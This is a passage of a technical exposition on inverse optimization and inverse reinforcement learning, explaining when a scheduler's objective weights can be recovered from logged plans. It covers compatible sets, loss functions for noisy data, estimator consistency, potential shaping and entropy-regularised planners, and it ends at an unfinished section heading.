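Strict convexity makes the decision unique, but the weights may still be ambiguous. Ahmadi and colleagues give a test for objectives of the form Σₖ αₖ fₖ(x), where the terms fₖ are known and the weights αₖ are not. The test uses a matrix Φ whose columns are the gradients of the terms at the observed plan. When exactly one constraint is active and its Lagrange multiplier is positive, the plan determines the weights up to scale if and only if Φ has full column rank, meaning that no column is a linear combination of the others.

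At (1, 3) the columns are (2, 0) and (0, 6), and the test succeeds. Adding a third term, the square of the total number of unmet jobs, (u_A + u_B)², makes the test fail, because its gradient, (8, 8), is a combination of the other two. The conditions still give w_A = 3w_B but allow any value for the third weight, because the total number of unmet jobs is 4 in every plan that uses the full capacity. The test also fails whenever the list has more terms than decision variables.

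Several plans can together determine weights that none of them determines alone. For plan k, let Pₖ be the matrix that removes the part of a vector lying along the active constraint's normal. If the plan is optimal, the objective's gradient Φₖα lies entirely along that normal, so PₖΦₖα = 0. With p unknown weights, the plans determine α up to scale when their combined equations have rank p − 1. This test doesn't cover vertices, where several constraints are active and each adds an unknown multiplier.

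### Choosing one cost vector from the set

When the compatible set contains many cost vectors, most software still returns only one, and that vector's meaning depends on the rule used to select it.

The classical rule selects the cost vector nearest to a prior guess. Gupta and Zhang (2020), in *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization*, use a version that recovers the true costs if the guess was correct. If the guess was wrong, the rule guarantees only costs compatible with the observed plans. According to *Identifiability and Exact Reconstruction of the Optimal Transport Cost on Finite Spaces* (2024), the method was meant to find costs near a given vector, not to recover the true costs.

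Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, propose the circumcenter, the cost vector whose largest angle to any compatible vector is as small as possible. They call that largest angle the uncertainty angle. They bound the regret of a decision, which is how much worse it scores under the true objective than the best decision would. If the uncertainty angle is below 90 degrees, a decision made by treating the circumcenter as the true objective has regret of at most the sine of that angle, assuming that the true cost vector has length one and that no two feasible plans are more than one unit apart. This bound holds for any new instance, and for some compatible sets no rule has a better one.

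After Day 1, the circumcenter lies 22.5 degrees from each edge of the wedge, which puts A's estimated share at about 71%, with a regret bound of 0.38. After the plan (2, 0) on Day 2, the estimate falls to 58% and the bound to 0.16. The bound limits the regret from acting on the estimate, but the true share may not be near 58%, because the data fit 50% and 66% just as well.

The circumcenter can also lie on the boundary of the set. Besbes and colleagues construct cases where a decision-maker who applies the rule in every period keeps incurring regret while each new observation removes very little of the set.

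The incenter, which Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023) introduce in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, is the vector inside the set that lies furthest, by angle, from its boundary. For a linear objective, the calculation is

minimise ‖c‖ subject to cᵀ(x − x̂) ≥ ‖x − x̂‖ for every feasible x,

and then rescale c to length one. Every rival plan has to cost more than the observed one by at least its distance from it. Since each part of the boundary comes from comparing an observed decision with a rival, the incenter can tolerate the largest disturbance to those comparisons before it stops being compatible. This makes it a sensible choice when the auditor worries about errors in the log. It is also easier to compute. The problem is convex when the set has an interior, while finding the circumcenter involves a step that is NP-hard in general.

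With two groups of customers, the circumcenter and incenter are the same. With three groups, the normalised set is a patch on a sphere, and the two centers can be far apart. In a long, thin triangle, for example, the circumcenter is about halfway along its length and the incenter is close to the short side.

Both centres also depend on the units. If the auditor counts A's unmet jobs in pairs and converts the answer back into a penalty per job, A's share at the centre after Day 1 drops from 71% to 68%, although the scheduler has not changed. The ends of the range stay at 1/2 and 1.

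### Why an audit should report the whole set

A single cost vector depends on both the observed plans and the rule used to select it, and a reader can't separate the two influences. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore report the whole cone of cost vectors and treat every member as equally valid. This is better for an audit because the operator can dispute any number that depends on the auditor's choice of rule.

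The full set of compatible objectives can still support firm conclusions. If the scheduler chose (0, 4) on both days, every compatible objective makes an unmet A job at least twice as bad as an unmet B job. If it chose (2, 0) on Day 2, the auditor can still predict some future decisions with certainty. For example, on a day when A's jobs take three times as long as B's, the scheduler would drop A's jobs first under every compatible objective, because c_A is at most 2c_B. If A's jobs take one and a half times as long, the compatible objectives differ on which jobs to drop first, so the auditor cannot predict the decision from the log.

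Zheng and colleagues use this to check whether an old decision is still good enough after conditions change. They compute the decision's suboptimality under every compatible objective and compare the range with a tolerance. The decision is adequate if the whole range is within the tolerance, and needs re-optimising if the whole range exceeds it. If only part of the range exceeds it, the result is indeterminate.

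Their example has six candidate decisions and three unknown weights, and the compatible set covers 40.6% of all possible weightings. When the spread of the costs changed but their averages did not, the existing decision had zero suboptimality under all of these weightings, so the verdict was "adequate" despite the ambiguity. When the cost of the existing decision rose by 25%, its suboptimality ranged from 0 to 0.088. This range extends to both sides of the 0.005 tolerance, so no verdict was possible. When the cost rose by 95%, the range was 0.084 to 0.335, entirely above the tolerance, so every compatible objective called for a new decision.

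### Single answers that come from assumptions

A modelling choice sometimes reduces the compatible set to one objective. In its comparison of inverse problems, *Uniqueness and reconstruction of reciprocal constitutive generators from equilibrium response maps* (2026) describes inverse optimization as yielding a set of objectives, from which one is selected by normalisation, the class of objectives considered, or regularisation (a penalty that favours some estimates over others).

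*Online Inverse Optimal Control for Control-Constrained Discrete-Time Systems* (2020) notes that fixing the scale of the cost vector is necessary for a unique answer but not sufficient. If the scaling rule fixes only the vector's length, an observed plan at a vertex of the feasible set in two or more dimensions is still consistent with infinitely many cost vectors. A rule that also forbids negative weights can leave only one, but the data did not determine that choice.

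Requiring non-negative weights could hide what an auditor is looking for. Suppose that on Day 1 the scheduler ran all of A's jobs and none of B's, leaving (0, 6) unmet and two hours idle. The active constraints are A's floor and B's upper limit, u_B ≤ 6, so the compatible penalties have c_A ≥ 0 and c_B ≤ 0. If the weights must be non-negative and sum to one, the only answer is (1, 0), which suggests indifference to B but doesn't explain why the scheduler left two hours idle when it could have run two more jobs. Without the sign restriction, the set includes penalties such as (1, −1), under which the scheduler gains by dropping B's work. A negative penalty need not mean hostility to B. Electricity might cost more than B's jobs are worth to the operator, and an auditor who had listed energy as a separate term could have considered that explanation.

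The list of candidate terms can produce a false single answer in the same way. "Treating the groups equally" could mean equal penalties per unmet job or per unmet hour. So far the auditor has counted jobs. If the auditor counts hours instead, Day 1's objective stays the same, but Day 2's becomes 2w_A u_A + w_B u_B, where w_A and w_B are penalties per hour. The plan (0, 4) on Day 2 then requires only w_A ≥ w_B, which Day 1 had already shown. The plans are therefore consistent with a declaration that they would have refuted if the auditor had counted jobs.

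If the scheduler chose (2, 0) on Day 2, counting hours gives w_A ≤ w_B. Together with Day 1, this leaves only w_A = w_B, whereas counting jobs left a range from 1/2 to 2/3. The extra precision comes entirely from using hours instead of jobs as the term in the objective.

*Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions* (Bečanović, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check on the list of terms. The check measures the distance from the observed behaviour to the nearest decision that would be optimal under some weighting of those terms. If the distance is large, no choice of weights makes the list fit the behaviour well. The check can't choose between jobs and hours here, since both lists reproduce the two observed plans exactly. The list based on hours would be especially hard to reject, because with equal weights it makes every plan that uses the full capacity optimal.

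## What can be recovered when plans are noisy or suboptimal?

Suppose the auditor has 100 days of records, all with the same jobs and capacity as Day 2. The scheduler left (2, 0) unmet on 90 of those days and (0, 4) on the other 10. Leaving (2, 0) unmet is optimal only if A's share of the penalty is at most 2/3, and leaving (0, 4) unmet is optimal only if it is at least 2/3. All 100 plans are therefore optimal only if the share is exactly 2/3, where the two plans tie. The operator could have this objective, since it results from penalising every unmet hour equally. Alternatively, something may have gone wrong on the 10 days.

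### Why plans may not fit

Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, name three sources of misfit: errors in the data, decision-makers who deviate from the best decision, and a forward problem that doesn't match the real one. In a log that covers several months, the objective may also have changed, which would be a fourth source.

The ten unusual days could have several explanations. The logging software may have recorded the wrong plan. The solver may have hit a time limit and returned the best plan found so far. The operator may have raised A's penalty for two working weeks. Or A's jobs may have had a deadline on those days, a constraint the auditor doesn't know about.

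The 100 plans are identical in all four cases, so the auditor needs other evidence. If the ten days were consecutive, that would suggest a change of objective, and the auditor could split the log and fit each part separately. A recorded plan that exceeds the cluster's capacity must come from a logging error or a mistake in the assumed constraints. Many solvers also report how far a plan might be from the optimum, which helps identify the days when they stopped early.

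### Four measures of misfit

When no objective explains every plan, or only an implausible one does, the usual approach is to choose the objective with the lowest average loss. A loss measures how far a plan is from optimal under a given objective. Four losses are common. The examples below apply each to the plan (0, 4) on Day 2 with equal penalties of 1/2, under which the best plan is (2, 0).

The distance loss is the distance from the observed plan to the nearest optimal one:

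min { ‖x̂ − x‖ : x is optimal under c }.

From (0, 4) to (2, 0) this is √20, or about 4.47.

The suboptimality loss compares costs instead of plans:

cᵀx̂ − min { cᵀx : x is feasible }.

The observed plan has a total penalty of 2 and the best plan has a total penalty of 1, so the absolute loss is 1. The relative loss is the observed total divided by the best total, minus one, which is also 1 here. Unlike the absolute loss, it doesn't change when the auditor multiplies all the penalties by the same number.

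The variational inequality loss is for curved objectives. It replaces the objective f by its slope at the observed plan and measures how much a move to another feasible plan could save at that slope:

max { ∇f(x̂)ᵀ(x̂ − x) : x is feasible }.

A linear objective has the same slope everywhere, so this loss equals the suboptimality loss and is again 1.

The KKT residual measures how badly the plan violates the optimality conditions under the most favourable prices:

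min over λ ≥ 0 of ‖∇f(x̂) + Σᵢ λᵢ∇gᵢ(x̂)‖ + ‖(λ₁g₁(x̂), …, λₘgₘ(x̂))‖.

For (0, 4), the best choice is a multiplier of 0.3 on the capacity constraint and zero on the others. These multipliers account for penalties of (0.6, 0.3) instead of (0.5, 0.5), which leaves a residual of about 0.22.

Chan and colleagues survey what researchers have proved about each loss and how hard it is to minimise:

| Loss | Guarantee | Computation |
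|---|---|---|
| Distance | Under certain conditions, the weights converge to the true ones | NP-hard in general |
| Suboptimality | For linear problems, the same bound as the variational inequality | A linear program for linear problems |
| Variational inequality | A bound on the average loss for new decisions | Convex for a large class of problems |
| KKT residual | None | Convex if the constraints are known |

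Under the variational inequality bound, the average loss on new decisions exceeds the average loss on the N observed decisions by at most an amount proportional to 1/√N. An auditor can therefore estimate how well the fitted objective will explain future plans, but can't conclude from the bound that the weights are right.

The suboptimality loss is popular because it is so easy to minimise. Strong duality turns the problem into

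minimise (1/N) Σᵢ |cᵀx̂ᵢ − bᵢᵀλᵢ| subject to Aᵢᵀλᵢ = c and λᵢ ≥ 0 for every day i,

plus a normalisation. Each day gets its own prices, and all days share one cost vector.

### How a few odd days produce a tie

The next table shows the average loss over the 100 days for different values of A's share.

| Loss | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2/3 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suboptimality | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.18 |
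| Distance | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 4.02 |
| KKT residual | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.040 |

All three losses reach zero only at 2/3. The frequencies affect how steeply the losses rise on either side, but not where the minimum is. With 99 days of (2, 0) and one of (0, 4), the estimate would still be 2/3, so one bad log entry can determine the estimate.

Suppose the true share is 0.6 and the solver stopped early on the ten odd days. The true penalties then have an average suboptimality of 0.04, while the wrong, fitted penalties have zero. Kitaoka calls the results of such fits "compromise weights". They can also predict badly. The true penalty for an A job is 1.5 times the penalty for a B job, but the fitted ratio is 2. On a day when A's jobs take 1.8 times as long as B's, the true scheduler drops A's jobs first, but the fitted penalties predict that it will drop B's first.

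The distance loss would also give no direction to an algorithm that improves its guess by small steps. It is 0.45 for every share below 2/3, drops to zero at exactly 2/3, then jumps to 4.02.

### When more data leads to the true weights

Aswani and colleagues treat each observed plan as an optimal plan plus random noise and choose the weights that minimise the average squared distance between observed and optimal plans. They assume that the forward problem is convex, that its feasible set is closed and bounded and has a nonempty interior, and that the set of possible weights is also closed and bounded.

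If the objective is also strictly convex, the fitted weights are risk consistent, meaning that their predictions become as good as the assumed forward problem allows, even if that problem is wrong. Without strict convexity the loss can jump, as it does in the 90/10 log, and Aswani and colleagues prove only a weaker result. They allow each fitted plan to fall short of optimal by a small tolerance ε, and the predictions then become the best possible for plans within that tolerance.

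For the estimated weights themselves to converge to the true ones, the model must be correct and meet a three-part identifiability condition. First, the noise must have zero mean and finite variance, and be independent of both the instance and the true plan. Second, as with perfect data, instances that expose each wrong set of weights must occur with positive probability. Third, under any fixed weights, the probability that two or more plans tie for optimal must be zero. Strictly convex objectives meet this third requirement because they never produce ties. Linear programs whose coefficients come from a continuous distribution also meet it, so strict convexity isn't necessary for recovering the weights.

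It isn't sufficient either. Aswani and colleagues give the example of a decision-maker who minimises (x − θ)² subject to x ≤ 1, where θ is between 0 and 2. The objective is strictly convex, but a decision of 1 is consistent with any θ from 1 to 2. If the objective is (x − θ − u)² instead, where u is a known input that varies, the decision at u = −1 determines θ exactly.

The proof splits the expected squared distance into the squared distance between the true plan and the plan that the candidate weights predict, plus the variance of the noise. The variance is the same for all weights, so it doesn't affect which weights fit best. This split works only if the candidate weights predict a single plan. If they allow more than one, the nearest plan depends on the noise, and the weights can achieve a small distance by fitting it.

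This happens in the 90/10 log, which fails all three parts of the condition. If (2, 0) is the true plan, the ten errors are all (−2, 4), so the noise doesn't average to zero. Every share below 2/3 gives the same decision. At 2/3 the plans tie every day, so the estimator can match each day's plan exactly.

### Why the easier methods can converge to the wrong answer

Aswani and colleagues also prove that two earlier methods are inconsistent even when the model is correct and identifiable: the KKT method of Keshavarz and colleagues, and the method of Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis, which minimises the variational inequality loss.

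Their counterexample has a decision-maker who minimises x² − (θ + u)x for x between 0 and 10. The true θ is 10, and the input u is 0 or 20 with equal probability. The best decision is 5 when u is 0. When u is 20, it would be 15, but x cannot exceed 10, so the best decision is 10. The recorded value is one too high or one too low, again with equal probability, so the data contain 4, 6, 9 and 11 in equal numbers. With unlimited data, the variational inequality estimate of θ converges to about 9.84 and the KKT estimate to about 6.59.

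Much of the error in the estimates comes from the recorded 9. The true decision was at the limit, and any θ between 0 and 10 would have put it there, so this record gives no information about θ. It adds the same amount to the distance loss whatever θ is. But if the decision-maker had really chosen 9, they would have left room unused, which is a worse mistake the larger θ is. The other two losses penalize this mistake, which lowers their estimates of θ.

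This bias matters most when decisions lie on the boundary of their constraints, as they almost always do in a linear program. In a simulation of a linear problem with a true θ of 1, the distance method's average error fell from 0.26 with 10 observations to 0.0009 with 1,000, while the KKT method's error stayed near 0.82 and the variational inequality method's near 0.48. Aswani and colleagues also fitted a trade-off between comfort and energy use to the thermostat settings in a building at Berkeley. With 1,000 observations, the distance method's mean squared prediction error was 1.31, compared with 2.22 and 2.21 for the other two methods.

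In one simulation where the assumed objective was wrong, the KKT method predicted better than the distance method when there were 50 observations or fewer.

The main drawback of the distance loss is that it is hard to minimise. Aswani and colleagues prove that doing so is NP-hard, even when the forward problem is trivial. In their proof, the forward problem is to find the number closest to a product aᵢbⱼcₖ, which only takes multiplication. But fitting the unknown a, b and c to noisy data is the same as best approximating a three-dimensional table of numbers by such products, which is known to be NP-hard.

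Two methods can get around this problem. The first tries every point on a grid of possible weights, since the problem is convex once the weights are fixed. With steps of 0.01, one unknown weight between 0 and 1 needs 101 trials, and five such weights need about ten billion. The second smooths the data by averaging decisions from similar instances, then minimises the suboptimality of the smoothed decisions. It is fast and consistent, but it requires a strictly convex objective and usually needs more data than the first.

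### Pooling repeated observations

When every observation comes from the same instance, Ahmadi and colleagues fit a single plan to all of them and report its compatible set. Under squared loss, the fitted plan is the one closest to the average of the observations among all plans that are optimal for some objective. If σ² is the expected squared length of the noise and K is the number of observations, the expected distance from the fitted plan to the true plan is at most 2σ/√K.

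The bound holds because the true plan is optimal for some objective, so the estimate is at least as close to the average as the true plan is. By the triangle inequality, the estimate is at most twice as far from the true plan as the average is, and the average is off by at most σ/√K in expectation. With a σ of one job, 400 observations are enough to bring the expected error below a tenth of a job. In simulations, the actual error was 30% to 39% of the bound.

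Pooling is also fast. In tests with 50 variables and 10,000 observations, a typical run took about 8 milliseconds with squared loss, or 8 seconds with absolute loss. The usual mixed-integer approach fits a separate optimal plan to each observation, and hit its ten-minute limit with only 100 observations. Averaging those separate plans afterwards doesn't help. Under absolute loss, the median error of the pooled plan, summed over the 50 variables, fell from 9.0 to 0.31 as the number of observations rose from 10 to 10,000, while the error of the averaged plans stayed around 18.

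However, the bound assumes that the noise averages zero, and Ahmadi and colleagues warn that this fails when all recorded decisions are feasible. If the noise averaged zero, the observed plans would cost the same as the optimum on average, and since no feasible plan can cost less than the optimum, each would have to cost exactly that. With a unique optimum, every observation would then be the optimal plan and there would be no noise. The plans a cluster carried out are all feasible, so in an audit the bound covers logging errors but not a solver's mistakes.

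The average plan in the 90/10 log is (1.8, 0.4). It uses exactly the available capacity, so it is optimal, but only for the objective in which A's share is 2/3. Squared loss therefore gives the same tie as before.

Absolute loss gives a different answer because it depends on the median of each coordinate. The median number of unmet jobs is 2 for A and 0 for B, so the pooled plan is (2, 0), and A's share can be anything up to 2/3. Adding the plan (0, 4) from Day 1 narrows the range to between 1/2 and 2/3. The equal penalties the operator declared fit this range but not a share of exactly 2/3, so the auditor's verdict depends on the choice of loss. The median is the right choice if the ten days were errors, but it discards the evidence of indifference if the scheduler was picking between tied plans at random.

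Ahmadi and colleagues add a second stage that moves the estimate to a nearby vertex unless this makes the fit much worse. In problems with 10 variables and squared loss, their method found the exact true plan in 75% of cases with 10 observations and in all cases with 1,000. Here, moving the estimate from (1.8, 0.4) to (2, 0) would add 20 to a total squared error of 180. The rule allows an increase of only about 8.3, so the estimate stays where it is. With four or fewer odd days, the rule would have allowed the move.

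### Outliers and unlucky samples

Shahmoradi and Lee (2019), in *Quantile Inverse Optimization*, show how unstable a fitted cost vector can be. In their example, the feasible set is a square with sides of 2.5, and the four observations lie near its upper right corner. The fitted cost vector is (0, −1). Moving two of the observations by 0.1 in each coordinate turns the vector 90 degrees to (−1, 0), as does adding a single outlier to the original data.

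This happens because the fitted vector is normal to one side of the square, so it can't change direction gradually. Shahmoradi and Lee call a method inverse-stable if it takes a large change in the data to eliminate all of its original answers. They call it forward-stable if the plans that are optimal under its answer are close to the observed ones. A method that returns a vector normal to one side is often not forward-stable, because every point on that side is optimal, including points far from the data.

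Their alternative is to minimise a quantile of the losses instead of the average. In the 90/10 log, minimising the 90% quantile finds penalties that fit the best 90 days as well as possible. Every share up to 2/3 fits those days perfectly, so the method gives the same range as the median. But the 95% quantile has to include some of the odd days and gives 2/3 again. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance how much of the log could be wrong. The calculation is also harder, because a mixed-integer program has to choose which observations to leave out.

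Distributionally robust methods instead protect against the risk that the sample may not represent the scheduler's usual behaviour. In the version Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues introduced in 2018, the analyst considers all probability distributions within a chosen distance of the observed data and minimises the loss under the worst of them. Chan and colleagues report that, with high probability, the true loss is then no larger than the value the method computes. For linear problems with the suboptimality loss, the minimisation is a large but manageable convex problem.

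Such methods still count outliers, and the 2018 version can give them more weight by minimising the average loss over only the worst part of the data, such as the worst tenth. For any share below 2/3, the worst tenth of the 90/10 log is exactly the ten odd days. At equal penalties their average suboptimality is 1, ten times the average for the whole log, so the pull towards the tie is even stronger.

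Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues' augmented suboptimality loss avoids the tie by keeping the margin from their incenter method, which grows with a rival plan's distance from the observed one. For imperfect data, the loss measures the largest shortfall from that margin:

max { ‖x − x̂‖ − cᵀ(x − x̂) : x is feasible }.

When the two plans in the 90/10 log tie, neither meets the margin, so the loss is now positive on every day. The average loss is lowest when (0, 4) costs 4.47 more than (2, 0), which puts A's share below 2/3. The majority of days therefore now determines which side of 2/3 the share falls on. The loss still doesn't identify the penalties, because any share from about 0.38 to just below 2/3 can reach the minimum. Adding a small penalty on the length of the cost vector selects 0.38, but that choice comes from the added penalty.

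### How good is the fit?

For a single suboptimal plan in a linear program, Chan and colleagues propose a measure of fit called the coefficient of complementarity, ρ. It is similar to R² in regression, which is the share of the variation that the model explains.

Under the distance loss, the best cost vector is the normal of the constraint whose boundary is closest to the observed plan. The measure ρ is one minus the ratio of the plan's distance from that boundary to its average distance from all the constraint boundaries. It lies between 0 and 1, and it equals 1 when the plan is exactly optimal for some objective.

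Suppose that on Day 1 the scheduler left (2, 4) unmet and two hours idle. The distance to the capacity constraint is 1.41, and the distances to the four limits on u_A and u_B are 2, 4, 6 and 2. These five distances average 3.08, so ρ is 1 − 1.41/3.08, or about 0.54. The fitted cost vector is the normal of the capacity constraint, (1, 1), which means equal penalties. This result follows from the idle hours, though the operator might welcome it. The plan (0, 5), which serves all of A's jobs and leaves one hour idle, lies on the lower limit of u_A, so its fitted vector is (1, 0).

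A wrong objective can still get a high score. In the 90/10 log, the penalties at the tie fit every plan exactly, so any measure based on these errors gives them a perfect score. Like R², ρ never falls when the model gains decision variables.

An auditor who only wants to test a declared objective can skip the estimation and check how far the plans are from optimal under that objective. With equal penalties, the plan is optimal on 90 days, and its objective value is twice the optimum on the other ten. If the solver's records show that it always came within 5% of the optimum, early stopping can't explain those ten days. The operator would have to point to a logging error, a missing constraint or a different objective.

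### Treating the plans as improvable

Kitaoka's outperformance inverse optimization, published in October 2026, tries to improve on the observed plans instead of explaining them. Its loss compares the best feasible plan with the best one that is at least as good as the observed plan in every component:

min { cᵀx : x ≤ x̂ and x is feasible } − min { cᵀx : x is feasible }.

(Kitaoka maximises benefits, so the signs are reversed here to fit penalties.)

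The earlier plan (2, 4) has two idle hours. If A's jobs have the higher penalty, the best plan is (0, 4), which is better than (2, 4) for A and the same for B. If B's jobs have the higher penalty, the best plan is (4, 0), which is worse for A than (2, 4). With penalties of (1/3, 2/3), for example, (4, 0) costs 1.33 and the best plan that leaves neither group worse off, (2, 2), costs 2, so the loss is 0.67. The loss is zero whenever A's share of the penalty is at least 1/2, so the method gives a range of possible penalties, whereas the distance loss gave only equal penalties.

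The method needs only a solver for the forward problem, so it also works when plans must use whole numbers. Kitaoka proves that if some weights outperform the decision-maker in every case, then weights that outperform the decision-maker in N observed cases will fail to do so in a new case with a probability that falls roughly in proportion to 1/N. Across five experiments with three optimisation methods each, the new loss gave better results than the ordinary suboptimality loss in 14 of 15 comparisons. But the new loss isn't convex, so the search may stop at weights that are only locally best.

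The new loss doesn't help with the 90/10 log. Both plans use all of the capacity, so no plan can improve on either for one group without hurting the other. The new loss therefore equals the ordinary suboptimality loss and gives the same tie at 2/3.

The method is also a poor test of equal treatment. Kitaoka proves that, for a certain class of feasible sets, equal weights always have zero loss. Day 1 belongs to this class. Because every job takes one hour, the scheduler can always fill idle hours with more jobs, and equal penalties make all plans that use the full capacity equally good. A scheduler that ran A's jobs first every day would therefore pass as treating the groups equally.

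## What can inverse reinforcement learning identify, and how does it compare?

So far, the auditor has mostly treated each day at the cluster as a separate decision. If unmet jobs carry over to the next day, the auditor needs inverse reinforcement learning instead. This method leaves more possible objectives than the one-day problem did, even when the auditor knows the policy exactly and the scheduler makes no mistakes.

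### The same program, applied to policies

Ng and Russell considered a finite number of states, known transition probabilities and a reward r(s) that depends only on the state. As in the earlier linear program for policies, the observed policy π̂ is optimal exactly when some values v satisfy

v(s) ≥ r(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that π̂ takes.

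Let P_π̂ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and P_a the matrix when the planner takes action a in every state. The equalities give v = (I − γP_π̂)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this into the inequalities gives

(P_π̂ − P_a)(I − γP_π̂)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a.

These inequalities are linear in the unknown rewards, so they describe a compatible set, as the optimality conditions did for Day 1, and the analyst again has to choose a member of it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains that Ng and Russell use a linear program to pick the reward function that separates the observed policy as far as possible from the alternatives. Dong gives a version where the observed action should beat every other action by a margin of one, with a penalty for falling short. The margin fixes the scale of the rewards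 and penalizes constant rewards, under which no action beats another.

A second way of writing the problem shows why the ambiguity is larger than on Day 1. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Apart from a scaling factor, the forward problem is

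minimise Σ c(s,a) μ(s,a) subject to Σₐ μ(s′,a) = ν(s′) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) μ(s,a) for every state s′, and μ ≥ 0.

Here μ(s,a) is the discounted frequency of taking action a in state s, c(s,a) is a cost (a negative reward), and ν(s′) is the probability of starting in state s′. Each constraint balances the visits to a state against the starts and arrivals there. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state corresponds to a vertex of this feasible set, so its compatible costs form a cone.

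The constraints on Day 1 were inequalities, so their dual variables could not be negative, but the balance constraints are equations, so theirs can have either sign. The auditor can therefore add any multiple of a balance equation's coefficients to the costs without changing the difference in total cost between any two policies. Day 1 had one such equation, since jobs run and jobs unmet always add up to 14. A Markov decision process has one for every state.

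### Potential shaping

In terms of rewards, this freedom is called potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions sum to

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀),

because every later Φ(sₜ) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. The total reward from s₀ falls by Φ(s₀) whatever the planner does, so the optimal policies stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999.

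Suppose groups A and B each have one batch of jobs waiting at the cluster (state S). The scheduler can finish A's batch first (M) or B's batch first (N), and then finishes the other (G). Completing both batches earns a reward of 10, nothing else earns anything, and γ is 0.9. Either order is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 from S. The scheduler runs A's batch first only because the software lists A first.

Now set Φ(M) = 5 and let Φ be zero in the other states.

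| Step | True reward | Change | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S→M | 0 | +4.5 | 4.5 |
| M→G | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| S→N | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N→G | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The −5 comes one step later, so from S it counts as −4.5 and cancels the +4.5. Both routes are still worth 9. But an auditor whose software returned the shaped rewards might wrongly report that the scheduler earns a bonus of 4.5 for serving A first. The auditor can avoid this mistake by comparing the totals for whole routes from the same starting state, because shaping shifts all these totals equally.

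### Feasible reward sets

A planner that always takes its best action shows which action that is, but not how much better it is than the others. Rearranging the optimality conditions, with rewards that can now depend on the action, gives all compatible rewards in one formula:

r(s,a) = v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) − d(s,a).

The values v(s) can be any numbers. The gap d(s,a) is zero for the observed action and any non-negative number for the others. With 10 states and 5 actions there are 50 rewards to find, and the formula leaves 10 free values and 40 free gaps.

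Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning call the compatible set of a Markov decision process the feasible reward set. Metelli, Lindner and others have studied how to estimate the whole set instead of choosing one member. According to Junca and Leiva, a central finding of that work is that estimation becomes infeasible for large problems, because the number of samples needed grows steeply with the number of states.

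In the two-batch example, the feasible reward set is easy to write down. The scheduler has only one real choice, so running A first tells the auditor only that

r(S→M) + 0.9 r(M→G) ≥ r(S→N) + 0.9 r(N→G).

This supports a statement about two routes and no statement about any single reward.

### What a planner's randomness reveals

Cao and colleagues study planners that randomise in a particular way. An entropy-regularised planner maximises its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, which measures how evenly it spreads them over the actions. It takes every action with some probability:

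π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ),

where Q(s,a) is the total that the planner can expect after taking action a in state s, and v(s) is the total it can expect from s onwards, both including the later entropy terms. If such a scheduler ran A's batch first on 73% of days and B's on 27%, the total for running A first would be higher by λ ln(0.73/0.27), or about λ. So an auditor who knows λ can calculate every gap from the frequencies.

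The values remain free. Cao and colleagues prove that for any choice of v, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′).

With 10 states and 5 actions, the policy supplies 40 independent numbers and leaves 10 undetermined, one for each state. Varying those 10 is potential shaping again, with −v as Φ.

They also ran a simulation of that size, with random rewards and a discount factor of 0.95. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly but were wrong, even though the fitting procedure was given the exact policy and transition probabilities.

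### Removing the ambiguity with a second environment

To separate immediate rewards from the value of future states, the auditor can observe two planners that have the same rewards but different discount factors or transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues call two such problems value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ p̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′)

can hold for all states and actions only when at least one of the functions w and w̃ is constant. (The tildes mark the second problem.) Each side is a change in the rewards that one of the policies would not reveal, so the condition rules out changes that escape both, apart from adding a constant. Their theorem covers two entropy-regularised planners whose problems are value-distinguishing. Either no reward function is consistent with both policies, or the policies determine it up to a constant.

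The false bonus for serving A first is an example. If the discount factor falls to 0.5, the true rewards make both orders worth 5, but the shaped rewards make the A-first order worth 4.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7 and the other worth 5. An entropy-regularised scheduler with the true rewards would choose each order half the time under either discount factor, so its behaviour at 0.5 would rule out the bonus.

Policies for two discount factors are not always enough to recover the rewards up to a constant. Suppose the rewards for leaving M and leaving N both rise by 5. The scheduler collects the extra 5 at the same step whichever batch it runs first, so its choices would not reveal the increase under any discount factor. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors always suffice for problems where the reward is quadratic, actions have a linear effect on the state and the noise is Gaussian. In their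 simulation, adding a policy for a discount factor of 0.25 also recovered the rewards up to a constant, with errors about a tenth of those from one policy.

With real data, the two environments must also differ enough. If they are nearly the same, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

A deadline can provide the variation too, because a planner behaves differently as the deadline approaches. If the rewards are the same at every step and the auditor knows the reward at the end, the auditor can use the changing policy to determine the other rewards up to a constant. The planner must be able to reach every state at a common time, and its actions must change how long it spends in each. A cluster that strictly alternates between day and night states fails the first requirement, so adding c to all daytime rewards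 and subtracting c/γ from all night-time rewards would not change any decision.

Amin and Singh showed that observing a planner that does not randomise, in suitably chosen environments, identifies a reward that depends only on the state, up to scale and an additive constant. The scale can't be identified because doubling all rewards doesn't change which action is best. With entropy regularisation and a known λ, doubling them would make the planner's choices less random.

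### Which uses the ambiguity harms

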